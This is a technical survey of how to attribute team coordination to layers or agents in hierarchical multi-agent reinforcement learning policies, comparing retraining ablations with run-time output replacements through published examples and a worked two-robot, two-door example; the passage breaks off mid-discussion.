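# Attributing Team Behaviour to Components of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies

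## Hierarchical team policies and what it means for a part to drive coordination

A hierarchical multi-agent policy is a learned system that controls a team of robots or simulated characters through several layers. Typically, an upper layer sets goals or picks manoeuvres for each team member, and a lower layer turns these into movement. When the team coordinates, for example when one robot passes a ball into another's path, engineers may want to know which part of the system produced the coordination, so they can reuse that part on a new team or inspect it when the teamwork fails. Identifying that part is called attribution. Few researchers have studied attribution directly in hierarchical teams, and much of the relevant evidence comes from single agents, teams without layers and teams of language models.

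Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that maps observations to actions, now usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

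In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act at once, and what happens next depends on all their actions together. A task is fully cooperative when the whole team shares one reward, and mixed when agents also have interests of their own. When a team of soccer robots shares a reward, a goal raises the reward of every robot, including one that stood still throughout. Ahilan and Dayan (2019), in *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, note that crediting each agent under such a global objective becomes difficult as teams grow. Two common practices also affect attribution. Researchers often train a team centrally, giving the learning algorithm every agent's observations, and then run each agent on its own observations alone. Teammates also commonly share one network, so they are copies of the same policy with different inputs.

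In a layered team, the high-level policy chooses goals, skills or corrections, usually not at every time step. The low-level policy uses that output and its own observations to choose an action at every step. A policy without layers is called flat and is used mostly for comparison.

### Four ways to join the layers

The simplest way to connect the levels of a hierarchical policy is to have the high level choose from a menu of skills. In *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams*, Su, Gao and colleagues (2025) taught four-legged robots to play soccer, mainly with two attackers against one defender. They first trained three skills separately, Walk, Dribble and Kick, each of them a network that sets target joint positions 50 times a second. Then they trained a high-level policy that picks one of these skills or a fourth option, Stop, along with one of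 eight directions, five times a second. The high-level policy receives the relative positions of teammates and opponents. The skills receive readings from the robot's own body, the command and (for dribbling and kicking) the position of the ball, but nothing about teammates. Nearly all apparent teamwork must therefore come from the high level, but some may come from hand-written rules that sit between the two levels. One of these rules blocks a Walk command that would lead into another robot, so when two robots keep out of each other's way, the cause may be this rule rather than anything they learned.

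With subgoals, the high level outputs a state for the low level to reach. In the system that Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present in *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, each agent's high-level policy produces a target position relative to the agent's present one, and the target stays in force for a fixed number of steps. The low level has no learned parameters at all. It computes an action that would drive the agent straight to the target, and then projects this action onto the motions that keep the agent clear of its neighbours. For agents at positions pᵢ and pⱼ the condition is

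‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖² ≥ (r + δ)²,

where r is a safety radius and δ a margin that widens with the speed at which the two are closing, to leave room for braking. Each agent applies the condition to the nearest agents and obstacles. So the low level in this system, unlike the soccer skills, itself responds to teammates, and part of the team's orderly movement is built into it by formula.

In HiMPo, the method presented in *Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzi, Alippi and Cini, 2025), goal messages connect the layers and pass through more than one level. The workers are the agents that act. Above them are sub-managers and a single top manager, which exist only as nodes in a graph. Information first travels up the hierarchy. Each worker encodes its observation, each sub-manager pools the encodings of its workers, and the manager pools those of the sub-managers.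 Goals then travel down as vectors whose meaning emerges in training. In one task, where robots explore a grid, the manager issued goals every ten steps and the sub-managers every five. Neighbours on the same level also exchange messages, so workers can adjust to one another without any goal from above.

The levels in HiMPo also learn from different rewards. The manager's reward is the average environment reward of the relevant workers. A sub-manager's reward combines the worker's environment reward with the manager's advantage, which measures how far the outcome exceeded what was expected at the manager's level. A worker's reward is only the sub-manager's advantage. Anything the workers learn about acting together therefore comes from a signal that the upper levels have already processed. This makes it rather hard to treat the workers' contribution as independent of the upper levels, even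 if the trained workers could perform without them.

The last kind of join is a learned correction added to a guiding command. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Contracts for Plug-Compatible Human-Humanoid Collaboration*, built a system for a humanoid robot that carries a large object together with a person. A vision-language model, a network that takes images and text as input, proposes a path for the object, and a geometric check accepts or rejects it. This happens about once every two seconds. From the path comes a nominal command u_nom. Twice a second a learned policy outputs eleven numbers a, each between −1 and 1, and the command becomes

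u = u_nom + Da,

where D is a fixed diagonal matrix that limits how large each correction can be. The eleven numbers adjust the robot's walking velocity and turning, the height of its centre of mass, the pitch of its torso and the positions of its two wrists. A whole-body controller then converts the command into joint torques 100 times a second. By the definition above the learned correction is the high-level policy, though a still slower layer, the path planner, sits over it.

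Coordination in this system can come from at least three sources. Both carriers derive their grasp targets from the same object path, so they would move more or less compatibly even if the learned correction were zero. The learned policy receives the partner's position and velocity and can adapt to them. The whole-body controller enforces clearance from the partner. Zhang and colleagues report mean success rates over nine simulated tasks of 77.1 to 82.1 per cent for three algorithms that trained two learning carriers together, against 56.5 per cent for a robot that trained with a scripted partner. The learned correction was present in all four cases, so the gap is evidence about how to train it but does not show how much of the carrying the correction accounts for.

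### Layers and agents

A team's policy can be divided by layer or by agent. *HAVEN* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2021) gives every agent a high-level and a low-level policy, so a team of three has six parts, which can be grouped into two layers or three agents. Finding that the high level matters does not show whether all three agents' high-level policies matter or only that of the agent nearest the ball. Here, a component is any part of the team's policy that can be altered separately: a layer, a module, or one agent's copy of either. Where teammates share a network, as in the soccer team, changing the weights changes every copy at once, but an experimenter can still alter the output of a single robot.

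The same authors use "coordination" both for the fit between an agent's two levels and for the fit between agents. Only the second sense is relevant to the question of what makes a team act as a team. A robot may collide with its teammates even if its low level perfectly executes the commands of its high level.

In the older design of Ahilan and Dayan the two divisions do coincide, because the manager is one of the agents and the workers are others. The manager's messages determine the workers' reward functions, and Ahilan and Dayan write that responsibility for coordination is "incumbent upon the manager". A trained system could in principle depart from this design, but one of their tasks leaves little room for that. A listener must go to one of twelve coloured landmarks, and only the speaker, which cannot move, receives the colour of the correct one. If the listener reliably reaches the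 right landmark, the speaker must have supplied the colour. Here one can settle the attribution by checking which agent receives which information. This check would not settle it for the carrying robot or the subgoal system, because information about others reaches more than one of their layers.

### Reward is not coordination

Most published comparisons report how well a team performed, which is easily mistaken for how well it coordinated. A coordination measure quantifies how far the agents' actions fit together, which is different from the team's reward. Two robots can fail at a task despite close coordination, for example by walking in step into a wall, and two others can win a match with little coordination because each kicks well.

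In the soccer experiments, the layered team of Su and colleagues won 98.3 per cent of 1,000 episodes against a static opponent, while a flat policy that they trained separately won 37.5 per cent. They describe the flat policy's ball control as unstable, with the ball frequently running out of bounds, but a team can lose in that way without any failure of teamwork. A static opponent also gives little occasion for passing. Su and colleagues do document passes and blocks in particular episodes, and they stress that no reward term explicitly encourages coordination, although one term rewards an attacker for approaching the ball only when it is the closest of its team, which comes fairly close to rewarding a division of labour. They do not report a measure of coordination that could be compared between the two policies.

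Guo and colleagues come closer, though only because of the tasks they happened to choose. They compared the full system with a version that keeps the collision-avoiding low level but lacks the learned high-level planner. In LidarSpread, where the agents must cover a set of goals and any agent may take any goal, the planner raised success from 49.17 to 87.29 per cent. In LidarTarget, where each agent has its own goal, success rose only from 70.97 to 71.93 per cent. Guo and colleagues call the planner "essential for effective coordination", and the contrast gives this claim some support, since the planner helped far more when the agents had goals to divide up. Yet their success rate counts agents that reach a goal without collision, and they also report that agents without the planner get stuck or take poor paths. A planner that steered each agent around obstacles, regardless of what the others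 were doing, could also raise that rate. In LidarBicycle, which also has fixed goals but uses vehicles that steer like a bicycle, the planner raised success by ten percentage points. The planner can therefore help in ways unrelated to dividing up goals, and nobody has measured how much of the gain in LidarSpread comes from such help.

### Three questions in one

Suppose one has a proper coordination measure. The question "which layer drives coordination?" is still at least three questions.

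One may be asking whether the team needed the component in order to learn the behaviour. To find out, one trains a new team without it and compares the two, a procedure known as a retraining ablation. Or one may be asking whether the trained team depends on the component now. For that one leaves the team as it is and changes the component's output while it runs, putting something else in its place, such as zero or an average. This is a run-time intervention, and whatever stands in for the missing output is the replacement value. If M is the coordination measure, the two procedures estimate

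M(full team) − M(team trained without the component)

and

M(full team) − M(full team with the component's output replaced).

Finally, one may be asking what fraction of the final action comes from the component. This is its output share, and one can compute it from a single action without removing anything.

A team may have needed a component to learn coordination but not need it after training, or the other way around. For example, a high level might send two robots to opposite sides of a field early in training, until the low level learns to keep them apart using its own observations. Without the high level, the team might never have learned to spread out, but switching it off after training would change nothing. The reverse is also possible. A low level that has always received commands may fail to coordinate when they stop, even though a new team trained without commands would have learned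 to coordinate by other means.

The soccer work illustrates how the skills a team uses during training can differ from those it uses once trained. Su and colleagues at first included an additional skill, Receive, with which a robot stops an incoming ball. The high-level policy selected it occasionally early in training but later abandoned it, because a robot that stops the ball has to turn twice before it can attack. Su and colleagues then dropped the skill. A run-time intervention on the policy that had abandoned Receive would have found no dependence on it. The finished policy provides no evidence about whether the early use of Receive helped or hindered learning.

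Output share can differ from both of the other answers. In the soccer team, the skills set every joint target, so output share measured at the joints would be zero for the high level, even though the high level picks the skill and the direction each time a robot passes.

In some special cases, two of the questions become the same. The low level of Guo and colleagues learns nothing, so it cannot have absorbed anything from the high level during training or come to rely on it. Training a team without the planner therefore gives the same system as replacing the planner's targets in the trained team with each agent's goal. In both cases, the fixed controller runs with the agent's goal as its target. Most hierarchical teams have learned parts in both layers, so the two questions remain separate.

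### Two robots and two doors

A small example lets us calculate what the different methods yield. Two robots, A and B, start at the same point and have 20 time steps to reach two doors. We write each position as (forward, sideways), with the start at (0, 0) and the doors at (20, 2) and (20, −2). The team succeeds only if the robots take different doors. As in LidarSpread, it does not matter which robot takes which door.

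At every step a robot moves by the sum of two vectors, one from each layer:

| | Low level | High level | Movement per step | Position after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | (1, 0) | (0, +0.1) | (1, 0.1) | (20, 2) |
| Robot B | (1, 0) | (0, −0.1) | (1, −0.1) | (20, −2) |

The additive form is the same as the carrying robot's, except that the low level's forward step replaces the guiding command and the high level's sideways step replaces the correction. The robots start from the same point, and two copies of one network with identical inputs would issue identical commands, so we have to assume that the high level also receives a label for the robot it is steering.

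The coordination measure is the robots' final sideways separation, |2 − (−2)| = 4 units. It is separate from success, as it should be. Robots that finished at sideways positions 3 and 7 would also be 4 units apart, but both would have missed the doors. The example contains no noise, neither robot reacts to the other, and every quantity is known exactly. Even so, the standard attribution methods give different answers about which layer is responsible for the 4 units.

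## Retraining the team without a component

Suppose we delete the high level of the two-door team, train a new pair of robots and measure their separation again. The result depends on whether the low level now receives the robot label that used to go to the high level. If it doesn't, both robots walk the same path and their separation is 0. This is 4 units less than the full team's separation, so the high level appears to account for all of the coordination. If the low level does receive the label, it can learn to output (1, 0.1) for robot A and (1, −0.1) for robot B. The separation is then 4, the same as the full team's, so the high level appears to account for none of the coordination. Both calculations are correct, but the first experiment removed the robot label as well as the high level.

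### How the comparison works

A retraining ablation therefore begins with an exact definition of the reduced variant. The experimenter can remove the component and connect its inputs to what remains, replace it with a fixed rule, or replace all the layers with one flat network. The definition must also specify the rewards. In HiMPo, for example, the workers' only reward comes from the level above them. Without the upper levels, the workers would need a new reward to learn from, and that reward would be a second difference between the two teams.

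The teams should also match in whatever else affects learning. Deleting a layer deletes its parameters, so the reduced team may need a larger network to have the same capacity. Both teams should train for the same number of environment steps, including any used to learn skills beforehand. Tuning is harder to match because researchers usually choose learning rates and reward terms while developing the full system. The reduced team may do badly only because these settings do not suit it, so a fair comparison should tune both teams equally thoroughly.

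Then there is chance. Networks start from random weights and agents explore partly at random, so two runs of the same method can produce quite different teams. A seed is the number that fixes these random choices in one run. If an experimenter trains n teams of each kind, the estimated effect on a coordination measure M is the difference between the two averages, and its standard error is

√(s²_full/n + s²_reduced/n),

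where s is the standard deviation across seeds. With five seeds and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points in each group, the standard error is about 6 points, so a difference of 8 points would mean rather little. With one seed there is no way to compute s. Running a single trained team through hundreds of test episodes does not help, because this shows how well that team performs and not how much the next training run would differ.

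Finally, we compare the two groups on reward and, separately, on coordination. The difference shows whether the component helped this learning algorithm reach a given level of reward or coordination within a given training budget. It does not show how the full team coordinates, because the reduced team may have learned a different solution. For example, robots without a high level might learn to watch each other, with one waiting until the other has picked a door. Their final separation would match the full team's, even though the full team relies on its high level for every sideways step.

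### What the layers contributed in four ant tasks

Even a large and reliable difference can have several causes. *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) tries to separate them for single agents. Its four tasks use a simulated four-legged robot called the ant. In AntMaze the ant walks to the end of a U-shaped corridor, in AntPush it must first push an obstacle aside, and in AntBlock and AntBlockMaze it pushes a small block to a destination. In the main hierarchical method, HIRO, the high level sets a target position every ten steps, and the low level earns more reward the closer it gets to that position. Each agent trained for 10 million steps, with five seeds. The hierarchical agents did well, while the flat agents made hardly any progress.

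A simple ablation would show that nearly all of the success depended on the hierarchy, but not why. When an agent observes the full state of its environment, a flat policy that decides afresh at every step can be optimal, so the layers cannot have been necessary for acting well and must have helped the agent to learn. Nachum and colleagues considered two ways this could happen. The layers might make it easier to learn from a given body of experience, or they might lead the agent to collect better experience through better exploration. Either benefit could come from how long each high-level decision lasts or from what it specifies, since a place to walk to is more meaningful than a torque at a joint.

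Nachum and colleagues first examined the length of HIRO's interval, which is ten steps and has two uses. When the high level learns, it treats each ten steps as one transition and sums their rewards. When the agent collects experience, it keeps each target for ten steps. They varied the two separately, as a training horizon, c_train, and an exploration horizon, c_expl. A training horizon of one step greatly worsened results in AntMaze and AntPush, but any longer horizon sufficed, and lengthening it further brought no consistent gain. A longer exploration horizon tended to improve results in every task except AntMaze, where it made no difference. Even with c_expl = 1, the hierarchical agent often made clear progress, unlike the flat agents, so length could explain only part of the gap between them.

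For the next experiment, Nachum and colleagues trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside a hierarchical one. The hierarchical agent learned as usual, while the shadow agent learned from batches that contained 70 per cent of its own experience and 30 per cent of the hierarchical agent's. The shadow agent chose joint torques directly and had no high level, so it could benefit from good exploration but not from learning in terms of targets. They also let it learn from rewards added up over several steps, as the high level does, and found that three steps worked best.

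The shadow agent performed about as well as the hierarchical agent in every task except AntMaze, where it did slightly worse. A flat agent that added up rewards in the same way but had only its own experience made hardly any progress, so the borrowed experience was essential. Nachum and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit of hierarchy in these tasks came from exploration.

If so, better exploration should help flat agents that have no hierarchical partner. Nachum and colleagues tried two schemes, both with rewards added up over three steps. In Explore & Exploit, one flat agent learned the task and another learned to walk to random targets. Every few steps, a random draw decided which agent acted next, with an 80 per cent chance of picking the task agent. In Switching Ensemble, five flat agents all learned the task and took turns at random. Both schemes matched the hierarchical agent,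 except that Explore & Exploit fell short in AntBlockMaze and Switching Ensemble in AntPush. Keeping the chosen agent for more than one step was almost always better than switching at every step.

When Nachum and colleagues merged the separate networks of HIRO, or of the flat schemes, into one network with several outputs, performance consistently fell. Using separate networks therefore improved performance in itself, and a comparison between a two-network hierarchy and a one-network flat agent includes this effect even if the parameter counts are equal.

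Nachum and colleagues limit their conclusions to the designs and tasks they tested, and they did not examine transfer to new tasks. In *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a much later overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) list exploration as one of several benefits, along with credit assignment (finding out which decisions led to an outcome), transfer, planning and interpretability. They add that a poorly suited hierarchy can slow learning or lead to worse policies, and that discovering a hierarchy can take more samples and computation than solving the task with a flat agent. In their account, hierarchical agents typically learn from less data but reach somewhat lower final performance. An ablation that stops after 10 million steps could therefore favour the layers even if a much longer one would favour the flat policy.

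The ant result also may not carry over to teams, because the argument that a flat policy can be optimal assumes that the agent observes the full state, and a team member usually does not. If a robot chooses a target when it sees a teammate and keeps that target for ten steps, the target still carries information about the teammate after the teammate goes out of view. A flat policy without memory loses that information. In a team, layers might therefore help the agents both to learn and to act once trained.

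### A flat team that also lost its ability to walk

In *Learning a Distributed Hierarchical Locomotion Controller for Embodied Cooperation*, Hong, Huang and Liu (2024) ran a retraining ablation on teams of simulated ants. In one task, the ants push a cylinder to a target. In another, they pass through a corridor that admits one ant at a time. In the third, two ants in a ravine move a block so that others can cross. Each ant's policy has three layers. The upper layer processes information about the surroundings and the nearest teammate. The middle layer, a recurrent network that keeps a memory between steps, issues target positions, and the lower layer moves the legs. Hong and colleagues first trained the lower layer on single ants, then froze it while the other two learned the team task.

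They trained five teams for each condition and tested each team 100 times. The middle column shows the success rates of a flat network, and the last column shows those of a variant without memory.

| Task | Full policy | Flat network | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing the cylinder | 76.8% | 0% | 9.6% |
| Crossing the corridor | 88.4% | 0% | 12.0% |
| Bridging the ravine | 50.4% | 0% | 5.4% |

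Hong and colleagues conclude from the zeros that hierarchy is crucial in complex tasks that require coordination. However, the flat team lacked more than layers. It had no pre-trained walking controller, which Hong and colleagues call "the foundation for success", so it had to learn to walk and to cooperate at the same time, although it received the same training curriculum and an additional reward for locomotion. The flat network also had no recurrent memory, and the last column indicates how much this alone can lower performance. The results show that the full design learns these tasks and that a flat, memoryless network trained from scratch does not. They do not show that coordination requires layers, since ants that cannot walk properly would fail at all three tasks however well they divided up the work.

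The variant without memory gives a cleaner comparison because it kept the walking controller. Its success rate was 67 percentage points lower than the full policy's at pushing the cylinder and 76 points lower at crossing the corridor. Hong and colleagues reproduced this variant from an earlier method, so it may differ in some details besides memory. Still, gaps of this size across five trained teams are good evidence that memory in the middle layer helped the ants learn the tasks. They also show that a pre-trained controller alone is not enough for success.

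The training procedure gives some evidence of where the coordination lies. Hong and colleagues report that ants using a model trained on a single ant all get stuck in the corridor, whereas after team training some ants hold back while others go through. Team training did not change the frozen walking controller, so whatever the ants learned about giving way must be in the two layers above it. This conclusion does not depend on the flat network.

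Success is also a poor measure of coordination in the pushing task. Hong and colleagues tested policies trained in teams of four on teams of other sizes. Success was 12.8 per cent with two ants and 82.2 per cent with five, although each ant had the same policy throughout. More ants can push harder and cover more ground, so a change in success need not reflect a change in coordination.

The same problem with pre-training arises in work on single robots. *Hierarchical Decentralized Deep Reinforcement Learning Architecture for a Simulated Four-Legged Agent* (Zai El Amri, Hermes and Schilling, 2022) compared five architectures, some with layers and some with a separate controller for each leg, running ten trials of each for 40 million steps. In the first task, walking to a target, every architecture learned from scratch. A flat one with four leg controllers learned fastest, and the best layered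 one was slightly slower. In the second and third tasks, which gave only sparse rewards, the layered architectures reused the frozen low levels they had learned in the first task, while the flat ones started again from scratch. Any advantage of the layered architectures in these later tasks could therefore come from their earlier training. The first task avoids this problem, but its comparison is also imperfect because the high levels learned from a different reward.

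### Changing one design choice at a time

A more careful ablation keeps the system whole and changes one choice in each variant. *HiComm* (Zhao, Jha and colleagues, 2026) did this with a method for exchanging messages between agents. An agent that needs information first chooses a topic group and then a teammate. The teammate chooses an item within that group and sends back its own raw observation of it. The hierarchy is in how an agent addresses its requests for information, so the experiment is evidence about the ablation method more than about layered policies. In the ablations, the agents were six simulated attackers facing defenders with a fixed policy, on a computer network with nine subnets of up to 16 hosts each. A group was a subnet and an item was a host.

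Zhao and colleagues retrained seven variants under two learning algorithms. In IPPO, each agent learns with an evaluator that uses only that agent's observations, while in MAPPO the evaluator uses information from the whole team during training. Four of the variants cut off a part of the communication system from the task reward, so that part learned only from an auxiliary signal or, for the query, did not learn at all. The table shows average team reward over 100 test episodes. The second row, a team without communication, comes from their main experiment.

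| Team | IPPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Full HiComm | 1,527 | 1,941 |
| No communication | 1,436 | 990 |
| Message is a learned summary of all the sender's host data | 961 | 1,109 |
| Message is the chosen entry, re-encoded by a small network | 844 | 1,544 |
| One choice among 144 hosts, without choosing a subnet first | 1,381 | 690 |
| No task reward for any communication module | 1,331 | 864 |
| No task reward for choosing the teammate | 1,481 | 1,645 |
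| No task reward for choosing subnet and host | 1,307 | 1,083 |
| No learning of the query | 1,422 | 618 |

The full system scored highest under both algorithms, and Zhao and colleagues infer that each of its design choices is necessary, but the scores support only a weaker claim. Under MAPPO, the team that chose among all 144 hosts at once scored 1,251 points less than the full system, while a team with no communication scored only 951 points less. One part of the communication system cannot sensibly be worth more than the whole system. More likely, choosing among all the hosts at once was hard to learn and the resulting messages misled the agents, in which case the ablation measured the harm done by a badly trained substitute as well as the loss of the original component.

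The order of importance also changes with the learning algorithm. Re-encoding the message was the most damaging change under IPPO and the second mildest under MAPPO, while the reverse was true of an untrained query. The two algorithms may depend on different parts of the system, but Zhao and colleagues give neither a number of seeds nor a spread for these results, so some of the reversals may be due to chance. Training time may be a reason for this omission, since one run took about 24 hours, and five seeds for each of the eight systems under both algorithms would take 80 days if run one after another.

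Patel and Truong (2026), in *Co2PO*, found a similar pattern in flat teams whose members share information on a blackboard. In the full method, an agent writes to the blackboard only when it predicts a hazard. Patel and Truong retrained variants with the same budget and scored them by feasible return, the best return at any checkpoint that stayed within a limit on safety costs. In the AntVel task, a blackboard that agents used badly was worse than none. The full method scored 1,468 and a team without the blackboard scored 1,365, while a team that wrote at every step scored 1,284 and one never taught to predict hazards scored 566.

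Their results also show that a component can appear helpful or harmful depending on the outcome measured. In AntMultiGoal, a navigation task, no variant met the cost limit, so Patel and Truong compared final returns instead. Removing the blackboard raised both the return and the safety cost, so the blackboard was a hindrance judged by return but a help judged by cost. Neither outcome measures coordination, so the experiment does not show whether the agents coordinated better or worse without the blackboard.

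### A control that separates the explanations

A better version of the ant experiment would vary layers, pre-training and exploration separately. Every team would receive the same observations and have recurrent memory, about the same number of parameters and an equal amount of tuning. The flat policies would also have to consist of separate networks, given what Nachum and colleagues found when they merged theirs. Six kinds of team would be enough:

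| Team | Layers | Learned to walk first | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | its own |
| B | yes | no | its own |
| C | no | yes | its own |
| D | no | no | its own |
| E | no | yes | partly from another layered team |
| F | yes | yes | partly from the same layered team |

Comparing A with C shows the effect of layers when both teams can already walk, and comparing B with D shows their effect when neither can. Comparing A with B, or C with D, shows the effect of pre-training. If E does much better than C, the flat team lacked good experience. F is needed because additional experience might help any team, with or without layers. Any remaining difference between F and E is a benefit of the layers that borrowed experience does not supply.

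Two of these conditions need care. A flat network cannot keep a frozen walking controller beneath it without becoming layered, so team C would first learn to walk to targets, with its inputs about teammates set to zero, and then learn the team task. Its weights would have to remain trainable, and for a fair comparison so would the walking layers of A and F. Borrowed experience is harder to arrange because Hong and colleagues used a learning algorithm that relies on fresh experience from the current policy. A shadow agent needs an algorithm that can learn from stored experience, so all six teams would have to switch. Stored experience also reflects how the layered team's members responded to one another, so a flat ant that learns from it may adapt to teammates that behave differently from its own. Experimenters could check for this problem with a flat team that explores as Switching Ensemble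 does, which needs no borrowed experience.

The six teams should be compared on coordination as well as success. In the corridor, one could count how often two ants try to enter at once, including only ants that reach the entrance. Poor walking would then not be mistaken for poor teamwork, provided that enough ants in every team get that far. Five seeds per team would require thirty training runs. Hong and colleagues report training a team within several hours on one workstation, so all thirty runs might take them a week or two, or longer if the new algorithm is slower.

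## Removing or replacing a layer's output in a trained team

Even thirty training runs would show only how layers help ants learn to cooperate. To find out whether a trained team relies on its high level now, we need to intervene on the high level's output at run time. The low-level policy is then identical with and without the intervention.

### Measuring the effect

The effect of an intervention on an outcome M is the average difference between the intact and the altered team over a set of starting states s:

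effect = average over s of [M(intact team from s) − M(altered team from s)].

As with retraining, it is best to report the effect on coordination and the effect on success separately.

The intact and altered teams should start from the same states, because some states are harder than others. Suppose the intact team succeeds from 90 of 100 starting states and the altered team from 80. If each team had a separate random set of 100 states, the standard error of the difference would be about 5 percentage points. If they share the states, and the altered team fails from the same ten states as the intact team and from ten others, the standard error is about 3 points. This standard error covers only the choice of starting states, so testing a claim about the training method still requires several training seeds.

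The effect also includes how teammates respond to the change. If a false goal sends one robot the wrong way and its partner follows, both errors count toward the effect.

### What to put in place of the output

Zero is the simplest replacement value, but its meaning depends on how the layers connect. For the robot that carries an object with a person, a correction of zero leaves the nominal command unchanged, so the experiment tests how well the pair performs with the planned path alone. In the subgoal system of Guo and colleagues, a relative target of zero tells the agents to stay put, so if they stop, the experiment shows only that they follow subgoals. Zero has no natural meaning in the soccer team's menu of skills. The closest equivalent is the Stop skill, which has the same problem because it also tells the agents to stay put.

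Replacing a layer's output with its average over many episodes tests whether the team needs that output to vary. A single average for all robots also erases the differences between them, while a separate average for each robot preserves any fixed division of labour. The average can also be a command that the high level would never give. For example, if the high level steers robots to the left of an obstacle half of the time and to the right the other half, the average command steers them into the obstacle.

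Freezing the goal that the high level issues at the start tests whether the team needs the high level to revise its decisions. *HM3D-M3* (2026), a benchmark in which teams of agents search for several objects, includes a related comparison. In one system, the agents normally share a board of goals. Replacing the board with a fixed assignment of one goal to each agent lowered success by 7.8 percentage points, although a score that also rewards short paths rose slightly, from 20.3 to 21.6. The agents took more direct routes but could no longer claim other goals they came across.

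Replacing the high level's goals with random ones tests whether its choices matter. In another system from *HM3D-M3*, the navigation policy stayed fixed while the goals came from random assignment, a hand-written rule or a learned assigner. The rule matched agents to candidate objects by travel cost, and the best learned assigner beat it by 16 points. Such a rule is a more demanding replacement than random assignment because the learned layer has to improve on a sensible alternative. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2025) found that choosing skills at random lowered success in every environment. But when skills are random, an agent's skill no longer suits its own surroundings or the other agents' skills. The mismatch with surroundings could explain the entire drop in success, so the result is not yet evidence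 about coordination.

Outputs from another episode help to separate these two losses. The trained high level did give these commands, in a realistic order, but they are unrelated to the present situation. If all the robots' commands come from the same other episode, they still fit one another, but if each robot's commands come from a different episode, they lose that fit too. A team that does much worse in the second case than in the first depends on the fit between commands.

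Finally, a robot can receive a teammate's output. Swapping two robots' commands tests whether it matters which robot gets which command, and giving both robots the same command tests whether the commands have to differ.

### The two robots with altered commands

In the two-door example, altering the high level's sideways commands for all 20 steps gives these results:

| Commands | Robot A | Robot B | Average separation | Success |
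|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +0.1 | −0.1 | 4 | 100% |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| One average for both robots | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Each robot's own average | +0.1 | −0.1 | 4 | 100% |
| Exchanged | −0.1 | +0.1 | 4 | 100% |
| Robot A's command for both | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0 | 0% |
| Independent random side, kept for all 20 steps | ±0.1 | ±0.1 | 2 | 50% |

Measured by zero replacement, the high level accounts for all 4 units of separation. Exchanging the two robots' commands is more informative. Each robot gets a command it never received before, and the team still succeeds every time. When both robots get robot A's command, robot A does exactly what it did in the intact team, but the team fails because robot B walks to the same door. Neither command is right or wrong by itself, because coordination depends on the two commands having opposite signs.

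This also explains the 50 per cent. When the directions are chosen independently at random, two of the four equally likely pairs send the robots to different doors. Random replacement therefore preserves half of the success without any coordination, and an experimenter who did not calculate this chance rate might credit the low level with the remaining success.

A random goal should also last as long as the goals it replaces. If we drew a new direction at every step, each robot would wander around the middle. The robots would be about 0.5 units apart on average and would reach different doors about once in 550 billion episodes. Most of the additional loss would come from the rapid changes of direction.

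Suppose instead that the high level chose at random, in each episode, which robot goes left. Replacing both commands with those from one other episode would leave success at 100 per cent, since the two would still be opposite. Taking the two commands from two different episodes would reduce success to 50 per cent. Each robot would get the same mixture of left and right in both experiments, so the difference in success could only come from the relation between the commands.

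An exchange preserves success here because any robot may take any door. If each robot had its own door, the exchange would reduce success to 0 while the separation stayed at 4. If we measured only success, we might then conclude that the robots no longer coordinated, when in fact they had still divided up the doors, but wrongly.

The low level outputs (1, 0) for both robots at every step. Its average output is also (1, 0), so replacing the output with its average changes nothing, and the measured effect is 0. Yet the robots cannot advance without the low level. If we replace its output with zero, they finish at (0, 2) and (0, −2), still 4 units apart but 20 units short of the doors. Replacing an output with its average tests for information carried by changes in that output, and a constant output carries none, however much of the movement it supplies. Both replacements correctly give an effect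 of zero on the separation, but only the zero replacement shows that the team needs the low level to succeed.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, make the search for missing information precise for parts of a language model by replacing a part's output with the constant a* that does the least damage on average over the whole set of inputs. No replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage on average, because a random replacement's expected loss is an average of the losses from individual constants, which cannot be lower than the smallest of those losses.

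Any damage beyond that of the best constant must then come from what they call spoofing, where the replacement makes the rest of the model act as if it had received a different or nonsensical input. They measured spoofing's share of the damage in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on a task of completing sentences with the right name. For the median part, the effect with the best constant was 11.1 per cent of the effect with zero, 17.7 per cent of the effect with an output from another input, and 33.0 per cent of the effect with the average. By this standard, most of the damage measured with the usual replacements came from spoofing.

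One could search for such a constant in a robot team by trying many commands in simulation, but for the two robots this method misses a layer's contribution, just as using the average does. The best constant for the low level is (1, 0), which has an effect of zero. If each robot can have its own constant, the best values for the high level are +0.1 and −0.1, which also have an effect of zero. The high level's commands depend only on the robot label, so two fixed numbers can replace the whole layer. This result is useful to an engineer who wants to know whether the team needs a learned high level, but it does not show that the separation came from something other than the high level's commands.

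### Inputs that the team never met in training

The two robots tolerate any command because their movement is a simple sum. A learned low level is trained only on the commands that its high level gave, in the situations where it gave them. Another command may produce useless movements that lead to unfamiliar positions, and teammates then have to respond to behaviour they did not encounter in training. This mismatch between the inputs in training and those in the experiment is called distribution shift. Because of it, the team's performance may collapse after an intervention even if the other parts could, with suitable training, have supplied most of what the component contributed.

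Setting an output to zero is particularly risky in this respect. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that zeroing even an irrelevant part of a language model can push later, relevant parts outside their usual range. Consistent with this, more of the model had to be kept to maintain its performance when the removed parts were set to zero than when they were replaced with averages.

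Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, derive a formal result for teams of language models that communicate by text. Suppose we delete an agent's message, and let p be the probability that the agent would have sent an empty message anyway. If a later agent reads the message word for word, the inputs that it receives with and without the deletion differ by at least

TV ≥ 1 − p.

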